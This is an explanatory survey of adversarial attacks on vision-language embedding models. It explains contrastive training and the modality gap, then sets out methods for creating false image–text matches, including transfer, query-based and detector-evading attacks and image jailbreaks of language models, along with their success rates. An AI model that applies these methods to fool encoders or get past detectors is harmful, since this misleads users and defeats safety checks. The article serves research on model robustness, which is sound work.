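# Embedding-space attacks on vision-language models: how false links between images and text are made

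## How do vision-language models place images and text in one space?

A vision-language model is an AI system that works with pictures and text together. People use these models to search photo collections by typing a phrase, caption images, answer questions about a scene and steer image generators. In the models described here, a component called an encoder first turns the picture into numbers, called its embedding, and every later step works from those numbers. Many of the applications that developers build on embeddings, called downstream tasks, treat two inputs as related in meaning when their embeddings lie close together.

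An embedding attack alters an image slightly, so that a person still recognises it but the model gives it the wrong embedding. The new embedding may be far from that of the true caption, or close to that of something unrelated, which creates a false match. An output attack instead targets the model's final answer. Understanding either attack requires knowing how embeddings come to represent meaning.

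### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Of the two encoders that Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, worked with, one produces 512 numbers per input and the other 1,024. The usual way to compare two arrows is by the angle between them. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

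$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is the dot product, 24, divided by the product of the lengths, 5 × 5, which gives 0.96. Encoders of this family usually rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere. Dividing by the lengths is then unnecessary, and the pair with the highest cosine similarity is also the closest together.

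In a shared embedding space, inputs of different kinds, such as a photo and a sentence, can be compared directly by how close they are. Closeness between inputs of different kinds is called cross-modal alignment, which is unrelated to a model's values or safety training. When the two inputs belong together, like a photo and its true caption, their closeness is called organic alignment.

### Contrastive training

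Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the OpenAI model whose design later models followed, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, the encoders had to produce embeddings that showed which of the N × N possible pairings were real. The team had started with a harder task, predicting the words of each caption, and found that matching images to captions made learning about four times as efficient.

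The training loss is a single number that falls as the matching improves. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, write it out in full. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction compares an image's similarity to its true caption with its similarity to all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction does the same for a caption and the images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect both fractions.

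Take three pairs with made-up similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a bridge | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

For the dog photo, dividing the row by 0.1 gives 3, 2 and 0, and raising *e* to those powers gives 20.1, 7.4 and 1.0. The true caption's share of the total is 20.1 / 28.5, or 0.71, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that share, 0.35. The cat photo has a share of 0.79 and a penalty of 0.24, and the bridge photo has a share of 0.94 and a penalty of 0.07. The three penalties average 0.218. The same calculation down the columns gives penalties of 0.17 for the dog caption, 0.41 for the cat caption and 0.07 for the bridge caption, which average 0.214. The loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.216. The cat caption has the largest penalty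 because the dog photo lies fairly close to it, so the next training step will push those two apart.

Lowering the temperature to 0.01, its value at the end of CLIP's training, reduces the loss for the same table to about 0.000015. The loss can hardly fall further, even though the dog photo and its caption are still 73 degrees apart. This is because the loss depends on how much closer each true pair is than the mismatched pairs, and once that margin is clear, there is little pressure to bring the true pair closer still. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a few points in a plane. The loss is lowest when every pair overlaps perfectly, but many other arrangements come very near that minimum, provided that each point's nearest neighbour is its true partner.

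But a low temperature increases the penalty for mistakes. If we swap the dog photo's first two similarities, so that "a cat" scores 0.30 and "a dog" 0.20, the penalty is 1.35 at a temperature of 0.1 and 10 at 0.01.

CLIP was trained in batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but set a floor so that it could not multiply similarities by more than 100, because training became unstable beyond that. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that when a single encoder handles both halves of each pair, this kind of loss favours embeddings that place matching inputs close together and spread evenly over the sphere as a whole. With two separate encoders, the second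 property fails in a way described below.

The trained encoders can sort images into categories that nobody specified during training, entirely by comparing embeddings. This is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each category, embeds the phrases and picks the one nearest to the image. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

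### Sound and text that never met in training

Contrastive training works for any two kinds of input that come in natural pairs. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby et al., 2023) extended it to six kinds: images (including video), text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Collecting examples that contain all six would be impractical, so the Meta team paired each of the other kinds with images. They took existing image and text encoders, trained as in CLIP, and froze their weights. Then they trained an encoder for each remaining kind of input to match the image embeddings, using the same contrastive loss. For audio, the pairs came from video clips and their soundtracks.

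Sounds and sentences became comparable even though no training example paired them. The audio encoder learned to place barking near pictures of dogs, where the words "a dog" already were. Geometry alone does not guarantee such a link. If a sound is 30 degrees from a picture and the picture is 30 degrees from a caption, the sound can be at most 60 degrees from the caption. But if both angles are 73 degrees, the angle of the dog pair above, the sound can be up to 146 degrees from the caption, so whether the link holds has to be measured.

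Girdhar and colleagues measured how well ImageBind's indirect link between sound and text works. On ESC, a collection of environmental sounds in 50 categories, ImageBind chose the right category name for 66.9% of clips. AudioCLIP, whose training included sounds paired with text labels, reached 68.6%, and the best specialised system reached 97.0%. ImageBind had much more difficulty finding the one recording that matched a written description. On the Clotho benchmark, it ranked the right recording first in 6.0% of searches and among the top ten in 28.4%. The indirect link is therefore good enough to tell categories apart, but much less reliable for finding individual recordings.

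### An image encoder joined to a language model

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write them, so chat assistants that discuss images need a language model. A common way to attach one is the LLaVA design, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents this design as a minimal template for such models.

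LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder to get a vector for each small patch of the image, taken before CLIP condenses the patches into the single vector it compares with text. A projection layer then converts each patch vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. This layer was a single matrix in the first version of LLaVA and a small neural network in later ones. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 converts 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120. The language model receives these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the word vectors of the user's question and generates its answer from that sequence.

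Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the projection, using 595,000 image–caption pairs, until the language model could reproduce the captions. They then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

CLIP and ImageBind have a shared embedding space in the strict sense, because their training objective compares embeddings of different kinds. The cosine similarity of a photo and a sentence is therefore a meaningful measure of how related they are. LLaVA has no such space for its visual tokens and words. Liu and colleagues call its first training stage "feature alignment", but that stage optimises the probability of the correct caption, which does not require the visual token for a dog to lie near the embedding of the word "dog". Instead,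 the language model learns to use both kinds of embedding, which have the same number of dimensions and sit in the same sequence.

An attacker can adjust an image so that CLIP embeds it close to a chosen sentence. With LLaVA, the attacker can still target an internal representation, such as the patch features or the projected tokens, but has to find out separately how the language model will interpret the result. Because the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA is an unmodified copy of a public one, LLaVA also inherits that encoder's weaknesses.

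### The modality gap

Even in a shared space in the strict sense, images and text do not mix. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photos and their captions with CLIP and found the two sets in completely separate regions. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the centre (centroid) of the image embeddings and the centre of the text embeddings:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

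Here $x_i$ is the embedding of photo *i* and $y_i$ that of its caption, both of length 1. In CLIP, the gap vector between the centres of the image and text embeddings had a length of 0.82. With a gap of that size, the average cosine similarity of the true pairs cannot exceed 0.66.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap between image and text embeddings to the start of training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into one narrow cone, two encoders start with different cones, and contrastive training then keeps them apart. Later experiments suggest that the contrastive loss plays a larger part. To remove every difference they could between the two sides, Fahim and colleagues used two image encoders, paired each of 2,048 images with itself, and shifted one set of embeddings to overlap with the other before training. After training, a linear classifier could tell the two encoders'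 outputs apart every time, though the centres of the two sets were only 0.06 apart.

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) found that a wide gap can form even when two encoders start with identical weights. They trained the encoders on distorted views of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the centres of the two sets of embeddings ended up 0.75 apart. At 0.09 and above, they ended up about 0.07 apart.

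They attribute the gap to how training penalises mistakes. Real encoders never rank everything correctly, and in the swapped example a single wrong ranking gave a loss of 10. Moving the dog photo's three similarities towards their average, so that the differences between them are a tenth as large, reduces that loss to 1.35 even though the ranking is still wrong. Making the similarities more alike in this way packs the captions into a tight cluster, separated from the images by the gap. This explanation fits the digit experiment well. For CLIP, it is probably one cause among several, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists others that researchers have proposed, including mismatched pairs and biased training data.

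Raising the temperature closes the gap but worsens retrieval. When Mager and colleagues raised it while training CLIP further on captioned photos, the distance between the centres fell from 0.88 to 0.02, but the share of photos for which the right caption came first fell from 75.8% to 49.7%. A modified loss, in which a small fraction of the wrong answers came from the same kind of input, cut the distance to 0.12 and kept retrieval at 75.8%, so good retrieval evidently does not depend on a wide gap. Sawai and Zhou link the success of attacks to an embedding's position along the gap, and Chowers and colleagues link robustness to the gap's size.

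### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a model go wrong. For images, it is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels. Researchers limit its strength with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel's colour values. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the full range (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). A budget of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by up to 16, about 6% of the range.

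The budget caps the change to each value separately. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attack may change all of them at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), also describes a limit on how many values may change. All such limits only approximate what people notice, and two perturbations with the same ε can look quite different.

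The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for testing image classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It runs as follows:

1. Begin with the original image, or with a random point inside the budget around it.
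2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would bring the attacker's objective closer.
3. Move every value a small, fixed step in the helpful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the budget, then repeat from step 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed a version that takes one large step. Taking many small steps, with a correction after each, follows a curved objective more closely. The procedure works with any objective that has a gradient. The objective might be the probability of a particular answer in an output attack, or the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and a chosen sentence in an embedding attack. A targeted attack aims for a specific result, while an untargeted attack aims for any result other than the correct one.

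Step 2 requires the model's internals, which attackers do not always have. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by features that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the full model and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker cannot see the internals but may be able to send inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture or have one component.

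An attacker without access to gradients can query the model many times, or prepare the attack on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target. An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mix of levels. They included only peer-reviewed work on systems built around a language model, so the tally leaves out attacks tested on CLIP alone.

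For vision-language systems, these labels also need to specify which component they refer to. The attacker in Sawai and Zhou's study has full, white-box access to the encoder but only partial access to the whole system, because it knows nothing about the captioner or image generator that will use the encoder's embeddings. Many real attackers are in the same position because developers build on public encoders.

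## How are true image–text matches broken and false ones made?

An attacker who can change an image's pixels can corrupt its embedding in two ways. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from that of the image's true caption, wherever it ends up. A targeted attack pulls it towards the embedding of an input the attacker has chosen. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call the results untargeted and targeted misalignment, where "misalignment" means that embeddings that should be close are not, or the reverse. They describe the targeted kind as imitating harmful content, but some of the attacks they list under it work for any target, including harmless ones.

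### Pushing an image away from its caption

Early attacks on models that combine images and text usually changed only one of the two. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, let the attacker change both. They tested CLIP, ALBEF and TCL; the last two have an extra encoder that merges the image and text embeddings. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one word of the caption. An attack succeeded if the true caption no longer ranked first when the model searched for a photo's caption. On CLIP, with the Flickr30K collection of captioned photos, replacing a word succeeded 19.6% of the time, changing the photo 56.2%, and doing both 64.0%.

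Altering both the image and the text does only a little more than altering only one, because changes computed separately can cancel out. In one example, altering the photo alone reversed ALBEF's prediction about whether the photo supported a sentence, but altering the sentence as well restored the original prediction. A photo and its caption start close together in a shared embedding space, and they stay close if both move in the same direction.

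The team's method, Co-Attack, coordinates the two changes. The attacker replaces the word first, because words cannot change in small steps, and then computes the image perturbation with the new caption fixed. For CLIP, the perturbation δ maximises

$$D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)+3\,D\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t')\big)$$

Here *f* and *g* are the image and text encoders, *x* is the photo, *t′* is the altered caption and *D* measures how much two embeddings differ. The first term pushes the photo's embedding away from its original position, and the second pushes it away from the altered caption's embedding so that the two no longer move together. Success on CLIP rose from 64.0% to 73.8%, and the share of photos whose caption fell out of the top ten rose from 52.9% to 74.9%. Gains on ALBEF were smaller. On a second photo collection, MSCOCO, Co-Attack was slightly worse than the uncoordinated attack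 at displacing ALBEF's top caption (58.8% against 60.5%).

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, found that such attacks mostly fail to fool models they were not built on. Co-Attack examples built on ALBEF succeeded 77.2% of the time on ALBEF but 15.2% of the time on TCL, which has the same architecture. The team traced about half of the failures to photos having several valid captions, five each in Flickr30K. An attack that pushes a photo away from one caption on ALBEF may leave it close to another on TCL.

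The paper's own attack, SGA, therefore uses the whole set of captions. The attacker alters every caption to move it away from the photo, then looks for one perturbation that moves the photo, at five different sizes, away from all the altered captions at once. Finally, the attacker alters the caption again to move it away from the altered photo. The success rate of attacks built on ALBEF rose to 45.4% against TCL and 97.2% against ALBEF itself.

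Transfer to CLIP was weaker, and most of the success there seems to have come from changing the text. SGA examples built on ALBEF succeeded on CLIP 33.4% of the time, compared with 23.6% for Co-Attack. Replacing a single word and leaving the photo untouched succeeded 29.3% of the time, while perturbing only the photo with ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded 9.0% of the time. An attacker who can upload a photo but cannot edit its caption would probably succeed at a rate closer to 9.0% than to 29.3%.

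The success rates in these two papers are not comparable. For Co-Attack on CLIP, with the same photo collection and budget, Lu and colleagues report 93.3%, while Zhang, Yi and Sang report 73.8%. The figures differ probably because Lu's team counted only searches that had worked before the attack.

### Pulling an image towards a chosen text

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, gave the attacker control over where the embedding ends up. An "adversarial illusion" is their name for an input with a false match: to a person it looks or sounds like the original, but its embedding lies close to something unrelated. The attacker picks an input *x* and a target *y* of another kind, such as a photo and a sentence, and minimises

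$$L(\delta)=1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)$$

The loss is 1 when the two embeddings are at right angles and 0 when they point the same way. The attack minimises it with up to 7,500 steps of projected gradient descent. The loss doesn't involve a classifier, captioner or image generator, so the attacker does not need to know which of them will later use the embedding.

The dog photo from the training example shows how the nearest label can change. Its similarity was 0.30 to "a dog", 0.20 to "a cat" and 0.00 to "a bridge". The attacker wants it to match "a bridge". Suppose the perturbation in effect adds *k* times the bridge caption's embedding to the photo's embedding, and the encoder then rescales the result to length 1. Suppose also that "a bridge" has similarity 0.5 to each of the other captions. For *k* = 0.75, the sum has length √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. The new similarity to "a bridge"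 is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60, and the new similarity to "a dog" is (0.30 + 0.75 × 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.54.

| *k* | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a bridge" | Loss | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | "a dog" |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | "a dog" |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 | "a bridge" |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.11 | "a bridge" |

The label changes from "a dog" to "a bridge" at *k* = 0.6, when both similarities are 0.51. The photo's similarity to "a dog" almost doubles because the captions lie fairly close to one another, but the label still changes because the similarity to "a bridge" rises faster. By then the photo is much closer to "a bridge" than the original photo was to "a dog".

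Zhang, Jha and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photos and gave each a random wrong label, phrased as "A photo of a ...". On ImageBind, the unaltered photos had an average similarity of 0.29 to their true labels (the organic alignment) and 0.09 to the wrong ones. Altering the photos within a budget of 1/255 raised the similarity to the wrong label to 0.57, and ImageBind assigned that label to 93% of them. At 16/255, the similarity was 0.96 and the success rate 100%. The angle between the image and text embeddings was about 73 degrees for a true pair and 17 degrees for a false pair at the larger budget. ImageBind had labelled only 67% of the unaltered photos correctly, a lower rate than the attack's success rate at either budget.

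AudioCLIP, another encoder for images, sound and text, was just as easy to fool. Its true matches had a similarity of 0.14. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and produced false matches with a similarity of 0.36.

The same objective works for sounds and for thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light. For each kind of input, the table shows ImageBind's organic alignment, then the similarity to the false target and the success rate at two budgets. An attack succeeds if the false label or caption ranks first.

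| Input | Organic alignment | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, matched to labels | 0.29 | 0.57, 93% (1/255) | 0.96, 100% (16/255) |
| Sounds, matched to labels | 0.11 | 0.28, 67% (0.01) | 0.78, 100% (0.05) |
| Sounds, matched to captions | 0.21 | 0.33, 48% (0.01) | 0.86, 99% (0.05) |
| Thermal images, matched to labels | 0.08 | 0.17, 87% (4/255) | 0.42, 100% (16/255) |

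ImageBind's training never paired sounds with text, yet an attacker can bring a sound far closer to a false caption than it is to the true one. The limits on changes to a sound apply to its spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time, so they are not comparable with the limits on changes to pixels. The thermal-image test was easy for the attacker because it had only two labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind already got 32% of the unaltered images wrong.

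False matches also affect systems that generate content from embeddings, though less reliably. The team fed embeddings of photos altered within 16/255 to BindDiffusion, an image generator, and had a separate classifier label the resulting pictures. The classifier ranked the attacker's target first for 64% of the pictures and in its top five for 92%. The generator was responsible for part of the shortfall, since only 42% of the pictures it made from unaltered photos received the right label. The same classifier still gave 77% of the altered photos themselves their original label, compared with 85% before the attack, so the perturbation had little effect on a model outside the attacked family.

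The team altered thermal street scenes to match a sentence about a crime, then asked PandaGPT, a language model that reads ImageBind embeddings, what the images showed. GPT-4o classified 68% of the answers as describing something unsafe, compared with none of the answers for the unaltered scenes.

### Attacks without the encoder's gradients

All those results assume white-box access to the encoder. Zhang, Jha and colleagues built three other versions for attackers without that access and tested them all at 16/255.

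The transfer version of the attack averages the same loss over one or more surrogate models. Examples built on ImageBind always worked on the vision-transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open-source CLIP, and vice versa. Examples transferred between AudioCLIP and the version of OpenCLIP that uses a ResNet, an older type of network, about 90% of the time. Between these two families, the success rate was 0% or 1%. Images optimised against both OpenCLIP models worked on both families, with success rates of 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP.

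However, these encoders are closely related, since ImageBind builds on a CLIP with a vision transformer and AudioCLIP builds on a CLIP with a ResNet. The test also used a partly trained AudioCLIP that probably still resembled CLIP, and the examples did not transfer to the finished version.

The query-based version needs no surrogate. The attacker makes random changes to the image, sends each version to the encoder and keeps the changes that improve a score, which rises with similarity to the target and falls with similarity to the other labels. In the worked example, penalising similarity to the other labels would hold down the score for "a dog" while the score for "a bridge" rose, so the label would change sooner. This probably explains why the attack reached 98% success on ImageBind with an average similarity of only 0.26, less than the organic alignment. The attack took an average of 18,942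 queries per image.

Such weak matches are enough to fool a classifier but not an image generator. The classifier did not rank the target first for any of the pictures that BindDiffusion made from these embeddings. After the full 100,000 queries, the similarity was 0.37, and the classifier ranked the target first for 38% of the pictures.

The team then attacked Titan, a commercial encoder whose internals Amazon does not publish. Queries alone succeeded on 30% of the photos, at about $1.26 per photo. The hybrid version starts from an image already built on surrogates and improves it with queries. Only 3% of the starting images fooled Titan before any queries, but 42% did afterwards, at about $1.08 each. The Titan tests used 50 photos, so the hybrid version succeeded on only six more than queries alone. The tests show that an attacker can create false matches in a closed encoder, but they are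 too small to show how much it helps to start from a surrogate-built image.

### Choosing a better target

Two later attacks keep the basic method but change what the image is pulled towards. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the modality gap, because of which an image pulled towards a sentence leaves the region where images normally lie. Its attack, CrossFire, converts the target into the same kind of input as the original. To make a photo match "A huge tiger", the attacker generates an image of a huge tiger with a text-to-image model, then pulls the photo's embedding towards the generated image's embedding. CrossFire minimises the squared distance between the two embeddings, which is 2 − 2cos for vectors of length 1, so the objective is the same as before apart from the target.

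On ImageBind, a real photo of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to the drawing and 0.29 to the sentence. A system that generates pictures or text from image embeddings should therefore be more likely to produce a tiger from an embedding near the drawing than from one near the sentence. Dou and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photos at 16/255. They counted a generated picture as a success if a classifier chose "a tiger" from ten animal labels, and a generated text if it contained the word "tiger". CrossFire succeeded on 98% of pictures and 87% of texts, compared with 51% and 47% for pulling the photos directly towards the sentence.

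CrossFire did much worse when the target had two elements. For "A dog is playing ball", it succeeded on 56% of pictures, and 14% of texts mentioned both the dog and the ball. The direct method's rates were 26% and 4%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, were concerned with a different weakness. An attacker seldom knows the exact words that a user will type. In their example, an image built to match "A photo of an elephant" came first in a search for that phrase but fell far down the ranking for "A walking elephant". Their attack, PTA (Proxy Targeted Attack), replaces the single target with a set of stand-ins:

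$$L(\delta)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y_j)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_i)\big\|$$

The $y_j$ are different texts about the target, such as captions that contain the word "elephant". Averaging over them pulls the altered image towards the middle of the group, where it is more likely to be close to a phrase the attacker did not foresee. The $x_i$ are ordinary images of the target. They keep the altered image near real ones, which makes software that looks for unusual embeddings less likely to flag it. The weight α sets how much closeness to the real images counts, and the team set it to zero in tests without a detector.

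The modality gap separates the texts from the images, so an embedding can't be close to both. The team worked out the best compromise for a simplified case in which the attacker can place the embedding anywhere. If the centre of the texts is 0.8 from the centre of the images, and the detector allows a distance of up to 0.3 from the image centre, the best position is on the line between the two centres, 0.3 from the image centre and 0.5 from the text centre. A narrower gap would let the attacker get closer to the texts without being detected.

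Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the three attacks at 8/255, using prompts and search queries that the attacker had not seen. The figures are average success rates over three encoders and two datasets per task. An attack succeeded if the altered image received the target label in classification, or ranked first for a text query about the target in search. When a detector was used, the image also had to evade it.

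| Attack | Classification | Search | Classification with detector | Search with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFire | 35.1% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Illusions | 93.2% | 46.5% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| PTA | 98.3% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 61.8% |

Without a detector, PTA's lead is much larger in search than in classification, probably because search queries vary more in wording than class labels do. Choosing a single target more carefully does not eliminate this lead. In a separate search test on ImageBind, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time with a random caption as the target, 18.1% with the most central of 5,000 captions, and 49.0% with PTA.

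The geometry of the embedding space may explain why CrossFire fails completely in search but succeeds 98% of the time with generated pictures. To come first for a text query, an altered image has to be closer to the text than every genuine photo of the subject. CrossFire places the altered image among the genuine photos, while an image pulled directly towards the text can end up closer to it than any of them.

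CrossFire's advantage with generated content may also be smaller than its first tests suggested, because the main comparison used the same target sentence for every photo. Sawai and Zhou gave each photo a random target and used a captioning model that works from the embedding. They counted an attack as successful if the target was among the ten labels, out of 1,000, that best matched the caption. On 100 MSCOCO photos at 32/255, Adversarial Illusions succeeded 55% of the time, and CrossFire and PTA each succeeded 54% of the time. The choice among the three methods' targets seems to matter little when the output is a caption.

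The PTA tests also complicate the earlier finding that false matches transfer only within a family of encoders. In the original tests, with a budget of 16/255, images built on ImageBind succeeded 100% of the time on one version of OpenCLIP and 0% on the other. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the direct attack at 8/255, the rate was 28.7% on both versions. The smaller budget could explain the fall from 100%, but not the rise from 0%. PTA raised the rates to 39.2% and 41.9%.

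The team also compared targeted and untargeted attacks by adding altered images to a searchable collection of MSCOCO photos. Before the attack, ImageBind ranked the right photo first for 41.0% of text queries. When altered images made up 10% of the collection, the untargeted attacks Co-Attack and SGA lowered that share to 37.3% and 36.9%. Images from PTA, a targeted attack, lowered it to 33.3% when they made up 0.1% of the collection, and to 20.0% at 1%. An untargeted image mostly disrupts its own match, but a PTA image can rank first in many searches that should have returned other photos.

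## How does attacking the embedding differ from attacking the output?

The attacks described so far do not target a downstream task. In an output attack, the attacker picks the sentence or label they want a particular system to produce, then looks for pixels that make it more probable.

### Two objectives for one system

Zhang, Jha and colleagues describe a typical system as two steps. An encoder *f* turns the image *x* into an embedding *e*, and a downstream task *h* turns the embedding into an answer *y*:

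$$e=f(x),\qquad y=h(e)$$

An output attack sets its objective on *y*. The attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

$$L_{\text{output}}(\delta)=\ell\big(h(f(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the system is from giving it. For a system that writes text, ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to the wanted words. An embedding attack sets its objective on *e*:

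$$L_{\text{embedding}}(\delta)=d\big(f(x+\delta),\,e^{*}\big)$$

Here $e^{*}$ is the target embedding and *d* is a distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity. In the untargeted versions, the attacker instead maximises the distance from the correct answer or from the original embedding.

The second formula does not contain *h*, so an embedding attack needs only the encoder. To compute a gradient for an output attack, the attacker has to run the image through the encoder and the downstream task, then backpropagate through both.

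Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, attack the output by optimising an image so that the model becomes more likely to write a fixed set of harmful texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, also target the model's output. They prepare questions about an image, along with answers in a style or with a slant the attacker has chosen, and optimise the image so that the model becomes more likely to give those answers.

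| | Embedding attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | The distance from the image's embedding, or another internal representation, to a target or to the original | The probability of a chosen answer, or of any wrong one |
| Access needed for gradients | The encoder | The encoder and everything after it, usually with a question or label |
| Cost of each step | One pass forward and back through the encoder | One pass forward and back through the whole system |
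| Tasks affected | Possibly every task built on the encoder, but unevenly | Mainly the task in the objective |
| How researchers measure success | Similarity to the target, and separately the output of each task | The output |

The two objectives are nearly the same in zero-shot classification, where the downstream task only compares embeddings. An attacker who has the encoders therefore has the whole system and can use either objective. But an output objective also rewards moving the image's embedding away from those of rival labels, while plain alignment only rewards moving it towards its target.

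### What it costs to attack the encoder alone

The image encoder is usually a small part of a vision-language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacked four open models in which the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. The share was highest in the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL, where the encoder has 670 million of the 3.7 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter version uses the same encoder, which makes up 0.9% of that model.

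Their targeted attack starts from a source image and a target image and takes 50 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between the two embeddings. On Qwen2.5-VL, with one Nvidia H100 processor, it took about 100 seconds per image. Optimising through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without producing a successful image. Leaving out the language model also reduced memory use on Qwen2.5-VL and Granite-Vision, from 44–47% of the processor's 80 GB to 13–16%.

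The time comparison covers one model, and the longer attack may have failed partly because of how the team configured it, since other teams have successfully optimised images through whole models. The memory saving is more likely to apply to other models because it comes from the encoder's small size. Sawai and Zhou ran their encoder attacks on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

Zini and colleagues then asked each model to describe the altered images in one sentence, and a separate language model judged the descriptions. With a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on all four models. The targeted attack was much less reliable. The description matched the target image 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Raising the budget to 51/255, at which people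 can usually see the alteration, increased the rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25% but left Phi-3.5-Vision at 2%.

The team randomly paired 1,000 source images with targets, so a typical attack had to turn one scene into an unrelated one. The success rates do not distinguish targeted attacks that failed because 50 steps did not bring the embedding close enough to the target from those that failed because the language model described the scene differently even though the embedding was close.

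An attacker also has to choose which of the encoder's outputs to move. LLaVA and similar models take CLIP's patch vectors as input, not the single vector that CLIP compares with text. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that if both attacks move their targets by the same amount, attacking the single vector changes the language model's input by at most about 3/√*n* as much as attacking the patch vectors directly, where *n* is the number of patches. For a CLIP encoder with 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about 19%.

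Their attack therefore minimises the cosine similarity between the altered and original patch vectors. They also proved that the change has to reach the language model when the projection layer is a single matrix *W*, as in the first LLaVA:

$$\|\Delta m\|\ge\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta v\|$$

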